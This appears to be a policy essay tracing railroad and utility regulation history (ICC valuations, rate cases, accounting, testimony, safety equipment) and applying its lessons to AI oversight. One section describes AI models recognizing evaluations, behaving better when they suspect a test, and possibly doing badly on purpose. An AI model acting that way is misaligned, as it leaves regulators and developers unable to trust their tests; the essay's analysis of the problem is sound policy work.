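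According to the newspaper report *I. C. C. Decides Rail Valuation*, a majority of the ICC decided, over four dissents, to value railroads at 1914 prices and ignore later inflation. TIME reported that the ICC valued the Los Angeles & Salt Lake Railroad at $45 million, while the railroad's officials claimed $76 million. The railroad sued, but in *United States v. Los Angeles & Salt Lake Railroad Company* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the figure because a valuation was only the result of an investigation and did not order anyone to do anything. The railroad would have to wait to challenge the figure until the ICC used it against the company.

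In its annual report for 1933, twenty years after the Act, the Interstate Commerce Commission (1933) described the original valuations as complete. On average, they described the railroads as of June 1916. The valuation bureau still had 910 employees in June 1933 and had received $2.75 million for the year. *Union Pacific ICC Valuation* (2014) cites the historians Ari and Olive Hoogenboom, who found that the bureau had at one time spent more than the rest of the Commission and that the valuation never settled whether the railroads' rates were excessive.

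In 1933 the ICC estimated that rebuilding the railroads, excluding land, would cost about $24 billion, or about $17.8 billion after subtracting for wear. At a 6 percent return, shippers would pay about $370 million more a year if rates were based on the higher figure. Engineers could count the bridges, but that didn't settle which figure to use.

The work wasn't entirely wasted. The ICC used the records to help reorganize bankrupt railroads and to advise on government loans to others, and it built a running inventory that it could update within about two months. The accounting historian Miranti argues in *The Mind's Eye of Reform* (1989) that poor statistics often kept the ICC from reaching its goals. The valuation shows that even good statistics were not enough when the legal standard was so vague.

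### The target return and recapture clause of 1920

Congress made rates depend even more on the value of railroad property before the ICC had finished its valuation. The Transportation Act of 1920 told the ICC to set rates so that railroads as a group, or in each region, would earn a fair return on that value. The Act set the return at 5.5 percent for the first two years and let the ICC add half a percentage point for improvements. In 1920 the ICC assumed a total value of $18.9 billion, so a 6 percent return would have been about $1.13 billion a year.

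A single set of rates high enough to keep a weak railroad running would give a strong competitor very large profits, so the Act included a recapture clause. A railroad that earned more than 6 percent had to put half of the excess in its own reserve and pay the other half to the ICC, which used it to fund loans and equipment for other railroads.

Suppose the ICC valued a railroad at $10 million and the railroad earned $800,000. It would owe the ICC half of its earnings above 6 percent of its value, or $100,000. If it persuaded a court that it was worth $13 million, the 6 percent threshold would rise from $600,000 to $780,000 and it would owe only $10,000. Any prosperous railroad therefore had a strong reason to challenge its valuation in court.

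The St. Louis & O'Fallon, a short line that belonged mostly to the estate of the brewer Adolphus Busch, did so. The ICC had valued its property at between $856,065 and $997,236 for the years 1920 to 1923, found that it earned more than 6 percent in each of them, and ordered it to pay. In 1929 the Supreme Court threw out the order in the *O'Fallon* case because the ICC had given no weight to the higher prices of those years. The decision put the ICC's other valuations in doubt.

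Traffic then collapsed, and the largest railroads' operating income fell from $1.25 billion in 1929 to $326 million in 1932, less than 2 percent of even the 1920 valuation. In 1933 Congress repealed the recapture clause retroactively, as the ICC had recommended, and the Treasury returned the money to the railroads that had paid it. According to the ICC, the fund had never been available for its intended purpose. It had been held in government bonds, earning about 5 percent.

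### Brandeis's alternative and the retreat from fair value

The 1923 case in which Brandeis complained of the vicious circle was about telephone rates in Missouri. The state commission had valued Southwestern Bell's property at $20.4 million, relying heavily on costs from before the wartime inflation. The Supreme Court majority thought it was worth at least $25 million, because witnesses put the rise in costs at 45 to 50 percent. Brandeis agreed that the rates were too low, but he wanted to abandon the Court's test.

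Brandeis showed how little the experts agreed. Five experts' valuations of one California water system ranged from $670,163 to $1,031,436. In Wisconsin, two state experts valued the same street railway at $600,000 and $1.1 million. People also changed their principles when prices changed. In the 1890s, when prices were very low, the public's lawyers argued for replacement cost because it gave a smaller number than the railroads' books. After the war, the companies argued for it. State commissions had largely stopped relying on it. In 363 cases reported from 1920 to early 1923, Brandeis found only five in which a commission had relied mainly on current replacement cost.

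He himself proposed basing rates on prudent investment, meaning the money investors had actually and sensibly put into the business, with a return that matched what the company had to pay for that money. The invented gas company would have a rate base of $80 million whatever happened to prices. That figure would rise only when the company added to its plant, and would fall as the plant wore out.

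Brandeis thought this was fairer to both sides, and gave an example for each. A company that raised $1 million in 1920 had to promise about 9 percent, or $90,000 a year. If prices then fell, its plant might be worth $600,000 ten years later, when the normal return was 6 percent, and the fair value test would guarantee it only $36,000. In the opposite case, a company paid for a $1 million plant with $750,000 of bonds at 5 percent and $250,000 of stock. If prices rose by 75 percent and the normal return rose to 8 percent, the test would entitle it to $140,000. The bondholders would still get $37,500, and the shareholders would get the remaining $102,500, a return of 41 percent.

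The prudent investment method also had problems. Someone had to decide which spending was prudent, though Brandeis would have presumed that all of it was unless evidence showed otherwise. The method also required good records, which old companies often lacked. As late as 1933, the ICC knew the original cost of only about 70 percent of railroad property. After a long inflation, prices based on old costs could be so low that customers used more than they would if they had to pay for new plant. But these problems were much smaller than those of valuing a telephone company that nobody was selling.

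The Supreme Court gave up the fair value test in January 1944, in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Company*. Hope had wanted a rate base of $66 million, nearly twice the commission's figure, based on an estimate that its plant would cost $97 million to rebuild. It also wanted to include about $17 million of old spending, mostly on drilling wells, that it had already charged to customers as running expenses. An appeals court sided with Hope, but the Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to three according to Gordon. Justice William Douglas wrote that fair value was the end product of rate-making and could not be its starting point. Brandeis had described the same circularity.

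From then on, judges would review the result of a rate order, not the method behind it. An order was lawful if it let the company run its business, keep its credit, attract new money and pay investors for their risk. The order for Hope easily met this test. The company had paid more than $97 million in cash dividends since 1898, although investors had put in only about $17 million for its stock. On its own valuation, Hope had earned only 3.27 percent a year from 1937 to 1940, yet it never asked for a rate increase in those years.

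The decision came more than five years after Cleveland's complaint. It simplified rate cases, but they still took up much of a commission's attention. In *Regulation and Efficiency* (1940), the Harvard political scientist Merle Fainsod had already complained that valuation left regulators with little time to ask whether companies were well run. He pointed out that a wasteful company with a small profit may charge its customers more than an efficient company with a large one.

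### Why a return on capital can reward waste

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that the rate formula could encourage wasteful investment. A regulated company recovers only what it spends on wages and fuel, but it earns a return on its capital. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising the money, each extra dollar in the rate base adds the difference to the company's profit.

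Suppose the gas company can raise money at 5 percent and the commission allows it to earn 6 percent on what it invests. To do the same work, it can hire a crew for $400,000 a year or buy a $5 million machine that will last twenty years. In its first year the machine costs $250,000 in depreciation and $250,000 in financing, which is $100,000 more than the crew. But the company makes no profit on the crew, while the machine brings in a return of $300,000, leaving shareholders $50,000 after financing. So the company buys the machine, and customers pay $550,000 that year for work that could have cost them $400,000.

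If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, the company instead has an incentive to avoid investing, even where investment would be useful. This was roughly Martin's complaint about the railroads. A commission therefore has to set the return close to the cost of capital, which it can't observe directly.

The effect has limits. A commission can refuse to count a wasteful machine in the rate base. Rates also usually stay fixed between cases, so a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. Economists who looked for the effect in electric companies during the 1970s got mixed results, so it is safer to treat it as a real temptation than as a proven account of how utilities behaved.

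### Training compute as a legal standard

Most parts of a rate case are irrelevant to catastrophic risk, but the history of fair value is a useful warning about laws that depend on a number that is hard to measure or soon goes out of date.

The obvious number to test is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) explains how it entered the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked by President Trump, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as do recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Regulators liked the measure because more compute had reliably produced more capable models, and because huge training runs need expensive chips that are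 easy to track. It also exempted small companies.

Compute is a much better measure than fair value in two respects. A developer can calculate it from its own records, and two honest engineers should get similar answers, unlike the two experts in Wisconsin. It also isn't circular, because a regulator's decision about a finished model doesn't change the amount of computing used to build it.

A threshold based on computing does go out of date, though. Caputo worried that developers were getting less out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and were turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Models have kept improving since he wrote, with help from both later stages of training and longer reasoning. California's law deals with part of the problem by counting later training towards its threshold, but it doesn't count the computing used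 while a model is answering a user.

Computing thresholds also become less accurate as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of skill at hacking halved every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only a quarter of that, or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but the state laws would no longer cover it, though the European one would. A harmless model that used a lot of computing would still be covered.

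A number can also take on a larger legal role than intended. Crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model is risky, and the European Commission can also classify a model as risky because of what it can do. Caputo nevertheless expected the regulator to rely mainly on the threshold in practice, because an office with few staff needs a clear way to decide which models to look at. Brandeis had noticed a similar change in the use of fair value. The Supreme Court meant it as a way for judges to catch extremely low rates, but commissions adopted it as their everyday method for setting rates.

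A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must report to a regulator and let it test their models, but a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. The regulator should be able to change the threshold without a new statute, and to cover a model below it when tests show that the model has a dangerous ability. This makes the law less predictable for developers, and they will sometimes dispute the tests just as railroads disputed valuations, but covering the right models is worth these drawbacks.

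The approach in the Hope case, which was to judge the result and ignore the method, is harder to apply to AI. A court could tell from Hope's dividends that the company was healthy, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that an AI developer has been careful, since a careless one will usually avoid catastrophe that year too. An AI regulator therefore has to examine methods, such as how a company tests its models and guards them against theft.

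An AI regulator should also be careful about what it rewards. Averch and Johnson's argument applies whenever a rule rewards an input. If a law judged developers by their safety spending or the number of tests they ran, they would have a reason to buy expensive tests that found nothing.

### Proposals to treat AI as a public utility

Some people want to borrow from utility law, mainly to stop a few companies from controlling who can use AI. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) starts from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made telephone companies open parts of their networks to competitors. The paper argues that chips, cloud computing and the most capable models are similar bottlenecks in AI. Their owners also sell finished products, so they can favor these over the products of customers who compete with them.

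For example, a small company might build a tool for lawyers on a developer's model. If the tool sells well, the developer could launch its own version, charge the small company more for access and keep the newest model to itself. Nebraska farmers had a similar problem with the railroads. Brookings proposes that an expert agency require access to computing and models on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms", along with rules that make it easier for customers to switch. It says this would not be micromanagement, because the agency would regulate the owners' conduct, not the technology.

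The case for regulating rates is strongest where there is a bottleneck, and customers for AI models have more choice than shippers at a country station did. Brookings itself observes that models are starting to become a commodity and that competition is reducing profits on them. Regulators therefore have more reason to examine chips and cloud computing, where there are fewer alternatives, than the models.

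Equal access can also conflict with safety. Developers sometimes discriminate deliberately, and sensibly, by first giving a model with strong hacking skills only to trusted partners, so that those partners can fix weak points before criminals find them. Brookings makes an exception for safety and national security, but a developer could use it as an excuse to shut out a competitor. The agency would have to decide which refusals were really made for those reasons, much as the ICC had to decide when two railroad stations were in similar circumstances.

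Brookings also argues that openness has to come first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But a government inspector can have full access to a model without the developer having to sell it to every competitor, and that would be the better arrangement for the most dangerous models.

The most serious objection to guaranteeing access is that the agency may soon have to decide what a fair price is, because a right to use a model means little if the owner can charge a million dollars a question. The agency would then need a rate base. If a model cost $1 billion to train and lasts one year, the whole billion goes into that year's prices, but if it lasts three years, only a third of it does. The agency would have to guess how long the model will last and decide whether customers should also pay for failed training runs. If a case took as long as Hope's, the model would be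 obsolete long before anyone knew the lawful price.

A narrower rule against favoritism would avoid most of the difficulty of setting rates. The regulator could require a dominant supplier to publish its prices and offer the same terms to similar customers, including its own products where it can separate them. To check that two customers paid the same price, the regulator would only need to compare their invoices, not value the company. The rule would need an exception for customers who pose a real security risk, and it would not stop a supplier from charging everyone too much.

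## Getting information from companies and staffing the regulator

A regulator can learn from comparing two customers' invoices only if the invoices are honest and the company has to hand them over. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) took nineteen years to meet both conditions. It began in 1887 with annual reports that it had no staff to check, and Congress did not let it send inspectors to read the railroads' books until 1906.

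### Annual reports and Henry Carter Adams

The Act of 1887 let the ICC require a yearly report from every interstate railroad, covering its stock and debt, dividends, property, wages, earnings and expenses. To turn the reports into statistics, the ICC hired Henry Carter Adams, an economist at the University of Michigan who was not related to the Massachusetts commissioner. Cornell had dropped him in 1886 after he gave a speech supporting organized labor. He ran the ICC's statistical bureau until 1911 while keeping his professorship.

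Adams first found, as the Massachusetts board had in the 1870s, that no two railroads kept their accounts the same way. He worked with state commissioners and the railroads' accounting officers on a common reporting form, which made the reports easier to compare. A railroad could still fill in the form from a misleading ledger. The Act let the ICC prescribe uniform accounts if it thought this practicable, but gave it no examiners to check whether railroads kept them.

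### What a ledger can hide

Suppose two millers each ship 1,000 carloads a year at the published rate of $50, and the railroad bills each of them $50,000. The railroad then pays one miller $5,000 for spoiled flour, although no flour spoiled, so he has really paid $45 a carload. The freight receipts show both millers paying the same rate, and the bookkeeper can record the $5,000 under damage claims or advertising. The annual report gives only company-wide totals, so a reader can't find the rebate in it.

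Uniform accounts make it harder for a railroad to disguise a rebate to a miller as payment for spoiled flour. If every railroad has to put damage payments in one account, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) can see that this one pays out 3 percent of its freight revenue in claims while similar lines pay 1 percent. An examiner then knows where to look and can ask for the miller's claims and some evidence of the spoiled flour. The difference alone doesn't prove that the railroad is paying rebates, because the line may just have bad track.

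A company can also inflate its costs without reporting any false figures. For example, a railroad with $5 million of property might earn $1 million in a year, spend $700,000 on running trains and ordinary repairs, and build a $100,000 bridge that will last fifty years.

| | Bridge counted as a running cost | Bridge counted as new property |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ordinary expenses | $700,000 | $700,000 |
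| Charge for the bridge this year | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | $200,000 | $298,000 |
| Return on property | 4 percent | About 5.8 percent |

A company asking for higher rates will prefer the first column, and one selling stock will prefer the second. Customers fare worst when the company mixes the two, charging them for the whole bridge now and adding it to the rate base later. The Hope gas company tried something like this with its old wells.

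The Hepburn Act of 1906 dealt with both tricks. It let the ICC prescribe every account and record a railroad kept, and made it illegal for railroads to keep any others. ICC examiners could inspect the books at any time. A company that refused owed $500 a day, and a clerk who deliberately made a false entry could go to prison for up to three years. To protect the companies, the Act also set a penalty of up to two years in prison for an examiner who leaked what he had read.

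*The Accounting System Prescribed for Railroads By the Interstate Commerce Commission* credits Adams and the ICC only with elaborating existing accounting practice, although it describes a change of purpose. A railroad accounting system from the 1860s aimed to show the year's results and the company's finances, while the ICC wanted to know what the property and the service had cost. Borrowing was probably sensible, since hundreds of railroad accountants had to use the result. *From Rate Regulation to Financial Control* presents the ICC's accounts as a way to reduce the railroads' advantage in information, and adds that in the 1920s the ICC also used them to discourage speculation in railroad securities.

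The Act's new power covered only "accounts, records, and memoranda". The Louisville & Nashville refused to show examiners its letters, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that the Act did not cover correspondence. This was a serious omission because a rebate is much easier to find in a letter promising it than in a column of damage claims. Congress added correspondence to the list in 1920.

An AI law could copy most of this. A developer may test a model hundreds of times before release and publish only some of the results, so its full records are something like a second set of books. The law could require the developer to log every safety test in a standard form, including the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. It could also let examiners read the whole log and the staff's messages about it, with prison for examiners who leaked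 trade secrets. This would add fairly little work for developers, because their engineers already record most of this information.

### The fight over testimony

Even when a railroad kept good accounts, regulators needed someone to explain them, and the people who could explain a rebate had often committed a crime. From 1889, a shipper who persuaded a railroad to favor him unfairly could go to prison for up to two years.

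In 1890 a federal grand jury in Chicago asked Charles Counselman, a grain merchant, whether railroads had carried his grain for less than the published rate. He refused to answer, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to testify against himself in a criminal case. The government pointed to a statute that barred prosecutors from using a witness's own testimony against him. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the Supreme Court decided that this was too little protection, and that only complete immunity from prosecution would be enough to make a witness testify. Under the statute, if Counselman had named an agent who paid him a rebate, prosecutors could still have obtained the canceled check from the agent and used it to convict him.

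In February 1893, Congress required witnesses before the ICC to answer questions and, in return, protected them from prosecution for the transactions they described. The government would therefore sometimes have to let a guilty person go to learn what had happened.

The next dispute was about who could punish a witness who still refused to answer. The ICC suspected that the Illinois Steel Company was getting rebates through several short railroads that it secretly controlled. William Brimson, who managed these railroads, would not say whether the steel company owned their stock. The ICC asked a federal court to make him answer, but the judge ruled that courts could not use their power to help an administrative inquiry. In *ICC v. Brimson* (1894), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The ICC could not fine or jail anyone for refusing to answer, but it could ask a court to do so.

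Theodore Brown, the auditor of the Allegheny Valley Railway, challenged the immunity law by refusing to tell a grand jury about rebates on coal. He argued that no statute could take away a constitutional right, and lost by five votes to four in *Brown v. Walker* (1896). The majority reasoned that a man who could not be prosecuted had no criminal danger to fear, even if his answer embarrassed him. More than five years had passed since Counselman's refusal, and if one justice in the majority had voted the other way, the ICC would again have been unable to compel incriminating testimony.

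Immunity could also block prosecutions. In 1906 a judge in Chicago freed meatpackers from an antitrust prosecution because they had given information to a federal investigator, and newspapers called the ruling an "immunity bath". Congress then limited immunity to people who testified under oath in answer to a subpoena. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* that corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so a company could not withhold its documents on that ground.

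An AI regulator would have an easier time getting testimony than the ICC did, because most penalties in the state AI laws are civil. Employees would rarely be able to refuse to testify under the Fifth Amendment unless they had lied to officials or broken into somebody's computers. A legislature should still include the subpoena power, the procedure for going to court and the immunity rule in the first version of the law. The ICC got them piecemeal, and railroads kept giving rebates in the meantime.

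### Wisconsin's professors

Wisconsin created a new railroad commission in 1905 and extended its authority to gas, electric, water and telephone companies in 1907. John R. Commons, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, drafted the 1907 law. He had just spent months studying city utilities in America and Britain, and he wanted the commission to value each company's property, prescribe how it kept its accounts and set service standards. He had also drafted the state's civil service law, which required most state employees to pass an examination.

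The first three commissioners were a lawyer, a state labor statistician and another Madison economist, Balthasar Meyer, who later served on the ICC for 28 years. William Pence, a professor of railway engineering, directed the engineers, whom the commission shared with the state tax commission. Other university engineers helped set and test the standards for gas and electricity. Sharing people this way was cheap and gave a small state access to specialists it could not have employed full time.

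The early commissions were small. Massachusetts's commission started in 1869 with three members and a clerk. Wisconsin paid each commissioner $5,000 a year in 1905. The ICC's first appropriation was $100,000, roughly $3.5 million in today's money, and each commissioner received $7,500. Its staff grew from about 180 people in 1905 to more than 500 in 1909, after the Hepburn Act gave it more work.

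### Experts or jurors

Historians usually describe the commissions as the reformers' way of bringing impartial experts into government. That description fits Wisconsin's commission well, but Glock, who traced how commissions took over the work of juries, thinks it does not fit most of the others.

Glock found that 30 of the 43 people who served on the ICC between 1887 and 1935 were lawyers and seven came from universities. Fifteen had held elected office or worked for a political party. Only 22 had any earlier experience with railroads or their regulation, by a generous count that would include a former brakeman. Fourteen of those 22 had gained their main experience in government railroad agencies. Augustus Schoonmaker, one of the first five commissioners, told President Cleveland that he did not know much about railroads. Senator Shelby Cullom, who had sponsored the Senate's bill, complained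 that another of the five, the former congressman William Morrison, "knows nothing about the subject whatever".

Glock argues that this was mostly deliberate. The founders wanted something like a jury, with several members from different backgrounds, but with members who served for years so that they could decide similar cases consistently. Georgia required one lawyer, one businessman and one member with railroad experience. The railroad attorney Walker Hines believed that "men become good commissioners by being commissioners". When Congress wanted scientists, it usually put them in ordinary departments, such as the Bureau of Animal Industry, which a veterinarian ran for 21 years.

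He is convincing about the commissioners but less so about the commissions as a whole. Henry Carter Adams was a specialist, and so were many of the examiners and valuation engineers who came later. Defending the plan for a Federal Trade Commission in 1914, Representative J. Harry Covington pointed out that the ICC had trained its own experts to collect the facts. The ICC was something like a jury with a large technical staff. Party politics also explains some of the early appointments better than any theory of juries. And the founders had few experts to choose from, since Charles Francis Adams recalled that no trained body of men existed when the first commissions began.

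AI experts do exist, but many of them work for the companies. A regulator could still have generalists at the top, since deciding whether a company took enough care is partly a matter of judgment that a sensible person can learn. But it could not wait for its staff to learn the subject on the job. The economist Frank Dixon complained in 1905 that a commissioner with a two-year term left just as he was becoming useful. In AI, much of what he had learned would also be out of date by then.

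### The American, British and European institutes

The American and British AI institutes have the opposite structure from the early ICC. They have specialists who can test a model, but no commission above them that can order a company to do anything.

The American body that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. It also lists guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation among the center's responsibilities, an unusual duty for an examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S.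 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need these because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out.

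| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About eight times CAISSI's yearly budget, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Comes from the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on work other than frontier models |
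| Technical pay | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | European civil service scales |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand documents and access, and fine a company that refuses |

The comparison of American and British budgets comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had lost two directors since April, one of them within days, and had no permanent head in November. The think tank IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a basic version. IFP wants the center to grow, so its estimates may be too high, but the administration also wants more money for it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million.

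A regulator's testing budget affects what it learns about a model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt. A tester has about an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed in 10 attempts, and about a 98 percent chance in 200. If the government can pay for only 10 attempts, a criminal gang that can pay for 200 would know more about the model than the government does.

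CAISI's lack of authority is a bigger problem than its budget. Nobody has to give the center anything or act on what it finds. The ICC of 1887 had about a third as much to spend after inflation, but every interstate railroad had to send it a report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The center had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

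Britain has the same legal weakness but has done better. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Developers choose what to include, so the documents may understate the American work, but the gap is consistent with the difference in resources. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it the extra £120 million. An advertisement for the institute's *Misuse Red Team* offers early access to several frontier models in addition to the salary. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, so interesting work has to make up some of the difference.

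That access depends on other people's goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a report that the White House asked American developers in September to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The British got access back after 17 days, but even that short interruption could have covered the whole period between a model's first outside tests and its release.

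The European AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and, if those are not enough, get access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, much as Wisconsin borrowed its engineers. The office still needs enough specialists of its own to know what to ask for and to notice when an outside expert makes a mistake.

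Of the three, Europe has the best legal basis and Britain the best record of testing. An American regulator would need Europe's power to demand access and something like Britain's staff. If Congress would pay for only one at first, it should probably start with the power to demand access. The ICC managed to hire people once it had books for them to inspect, and even good testers can do little with a model that a company won't show them.

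### Models that notice a test

A railroad could falsify its ledger before an examiner read it, but the examination itself did not change the figures. Testing an AI model is different because some models show signs of recognizing a test and may behave better during one.

Models' apparent awareness of being tested has already spoiled at least one evaluation. Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an independent testing group, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model in February 2026. Apollo saw no serious misbehavior in its first tests, but the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without a lot more work, and it declined to give a formal assessment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*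 (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor had.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 suggests that some models act differently when they suspect a test, though suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is good evidence of a problem, but interfering with a model's internal workings can have other effects too, so the experiment doesn't reliably measure how large the problem is.

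Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary tasks but never in those it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80 percent of the regulator's tests. In 1,000 tests, the regulator would expect to see about two failures (1,000 × 20 percent × 1 percent), while 1,000 ordinary tasks would produce about ten. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognize most of those too.

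A model that notices it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of how it behaves than for tests of what it can do. In a chemistry test, for example, it will usually still try to answer the questions, unless it deliberately does badly. Developers can accidentally make the problem worse by training a model not to mention that it suspects a test, because it may still suspect one without writing it down. A regulator should therefore ask how the developer trained the model, as well as how it scored.

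The closest equivalent to a railroad's ledger is the record of what a model did in ordinary use, before any examiner took an interest in it. A regulator could have a developer search a sample of these records for serious misbehavior and compare the rate with the rate in its tests. If the model behaves much better in the tests, the regulator should stop relying on them. Customers' conversations are private, so the developer would first have to remove names and other identifying details, and examiners would need a secrecy rule like the one Congress wrote in 1906. A model that nobody has used yet has no such records, so testers have to build tasks that look like real work, and developers have to let them examine the model's internal workings. Few voluntary agreements are likely to guarantee that access.

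## Reporting accidents and requiring safety equipment

A regulator can also learn from past failures. The early commissions, best known for their fights over prices, also investigated railroad accidents and pressed for safer equipment. This safety work is the part of their work most similar to overseeing AI.

### The Revere collision

On the evening of August 26, 1871, an express train bound for Portland, Maine, ran into the back of a local train stopped at Revere, a few miles outside Boston. The collision killed 29 people and injured 57. Both trains belonged to the Eastern Railroad, which was running 192 trains a day that week on a schedule written for 152.

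The trouble began at a junction where a single-track branch left the main line. No train could enter the branch until the one due from the other direction had come off it, and that train was late because its engine had broken down. The employee who usually moved waiting trains out of the way was sick, and his substitute left them blocking the main line. The Eastern could have telegraphed orders for the branch trains to pass each other somewhere else, but it did not direct its trains by telegraph.

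When the line cleared, the local set off just ahead of the much faster express, and neither crew realized how close the other was. The local had two dim red lanterns at the back. The express was about 800 feet away when the crews saw the danger. The express had only hand brakes, which brakemen had to tighten after the engineer whistled to them, and it was still moving at about ten miles an hour when it hit the local.

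Charles Francis Adams and the Massachusetts railroad board held hearings on the Revere wreck. According to American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere*, a conductor testified that he had often complained about the hand brakes to the superintendent, who told him to do the best he could. Adams then called witnesses from other railroads. Some of these railroads had used air brakes, which let the engineer brake the whole train at once, for up to two years, and one had used the telegraph since 1857. This testimony made it hard for the Eastern Railroad to argue that the safer methods were untried.

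In its January 1872 report, quoted in *Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station* (Blanchard, 2023), the board blamed the collision on slack discipline, a shortage of cars, the lack of a siding at the junction and a telegraph on the branch, and more excursion business than the line could handle. The board could not order the company to fix any of these problems, but it pressed the railroads to adopt better equipment, including air brakes and the Miller platform, a stronger car end that helped stop one car from crushing the next. In 1873 it began requiring them to report how many cars had the platform.

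The Eastern's new manager started directing trains by telegraph, and the company soon bought air brakes. Adams's 1879 account, online as the Catskill Archive's *Novel Appliances*, describes managers insisting that their old hand brakes were better, but they gave in fairly quickly. A year after the collision, 415 cars in Massachusetts had air brakes, and three years after it, 997 did. By 1878, the Miller platform was on 1,685 of the 1,792 cars that companies reported.

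Adams also pointed out that Massachusetts railroads carried 230 million passengers in the seven years after Revere, and only two of them were killed by causes beyond their control. He was judging his own board's work, and his count left out employees. Luck may have helped too. If a disaster like Revere happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 50% chance of seven years without one, even without any safety improvements.

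The next disaster, in 1887, had a different cause: a bridge at Roslindale collapsed under a Boston & Providence train, killing more than twenty people. The Boston & Providence was the one railroad Adams had praised for having air brakes before the Revere accident. The commissioners found that its officers had never looked into the standing of the company they hired to build the bridge, according to the summary of their report in the Jamaica Plain Historical Society's *Bussey Bridge Defects Report*.

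The Revere collision cost the Eastern Railroad more than half a million dollars, and Adams expected such losses to make companies buy better equipment. But William Galt, a member of a British royal commission on railway accidents, argued that paying for the occasional accident was often cheaper. If good brakes cost a railroad $40,000 a year and prevented one $500,000 collision every twenty years, the railroad would save $15,000 a year by leaving them off, because the collisions would cost an average of only $25,000 a year. Galt's argument was even stronger for accidents to employees, because those cost a railroad very little.

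### How railroads tested couplers and brakes

The Revere accident killed passengers in one evening, near a city with many newspapers, while railroad workers mostly died one at a time. To join two freight cars, a man stood between them, guided an iron link into a slot as they came together, and dropped in a pin. To slow a freight train, brakemen walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car, and some fell off or hit a low bridge. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the economist Mark Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 which found that only about half the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation. The average payment was about half a year's wages.

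Better equipment existed, but making it work on freight trains took years. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, 7,224 American cars had George Westinghouse's automatic air brake by 1880. On a long freight train, though, the front cars braked first and the rear cars slammed into them. The Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body, tested brakes on fifty-car trains at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, and Westinghouse redesigned his brake to act faster. The association also chose a standard coupler, based on Eli Janney's design, which locked by itself when two cars met.

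Several states had meanwhile passed their own coupler laws, and some of them approved designs that would not couple with one another. This was a nuisance for railroads whose cars crossed many states. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) says this problem persuaded the American Railway Association to support a single federal law.

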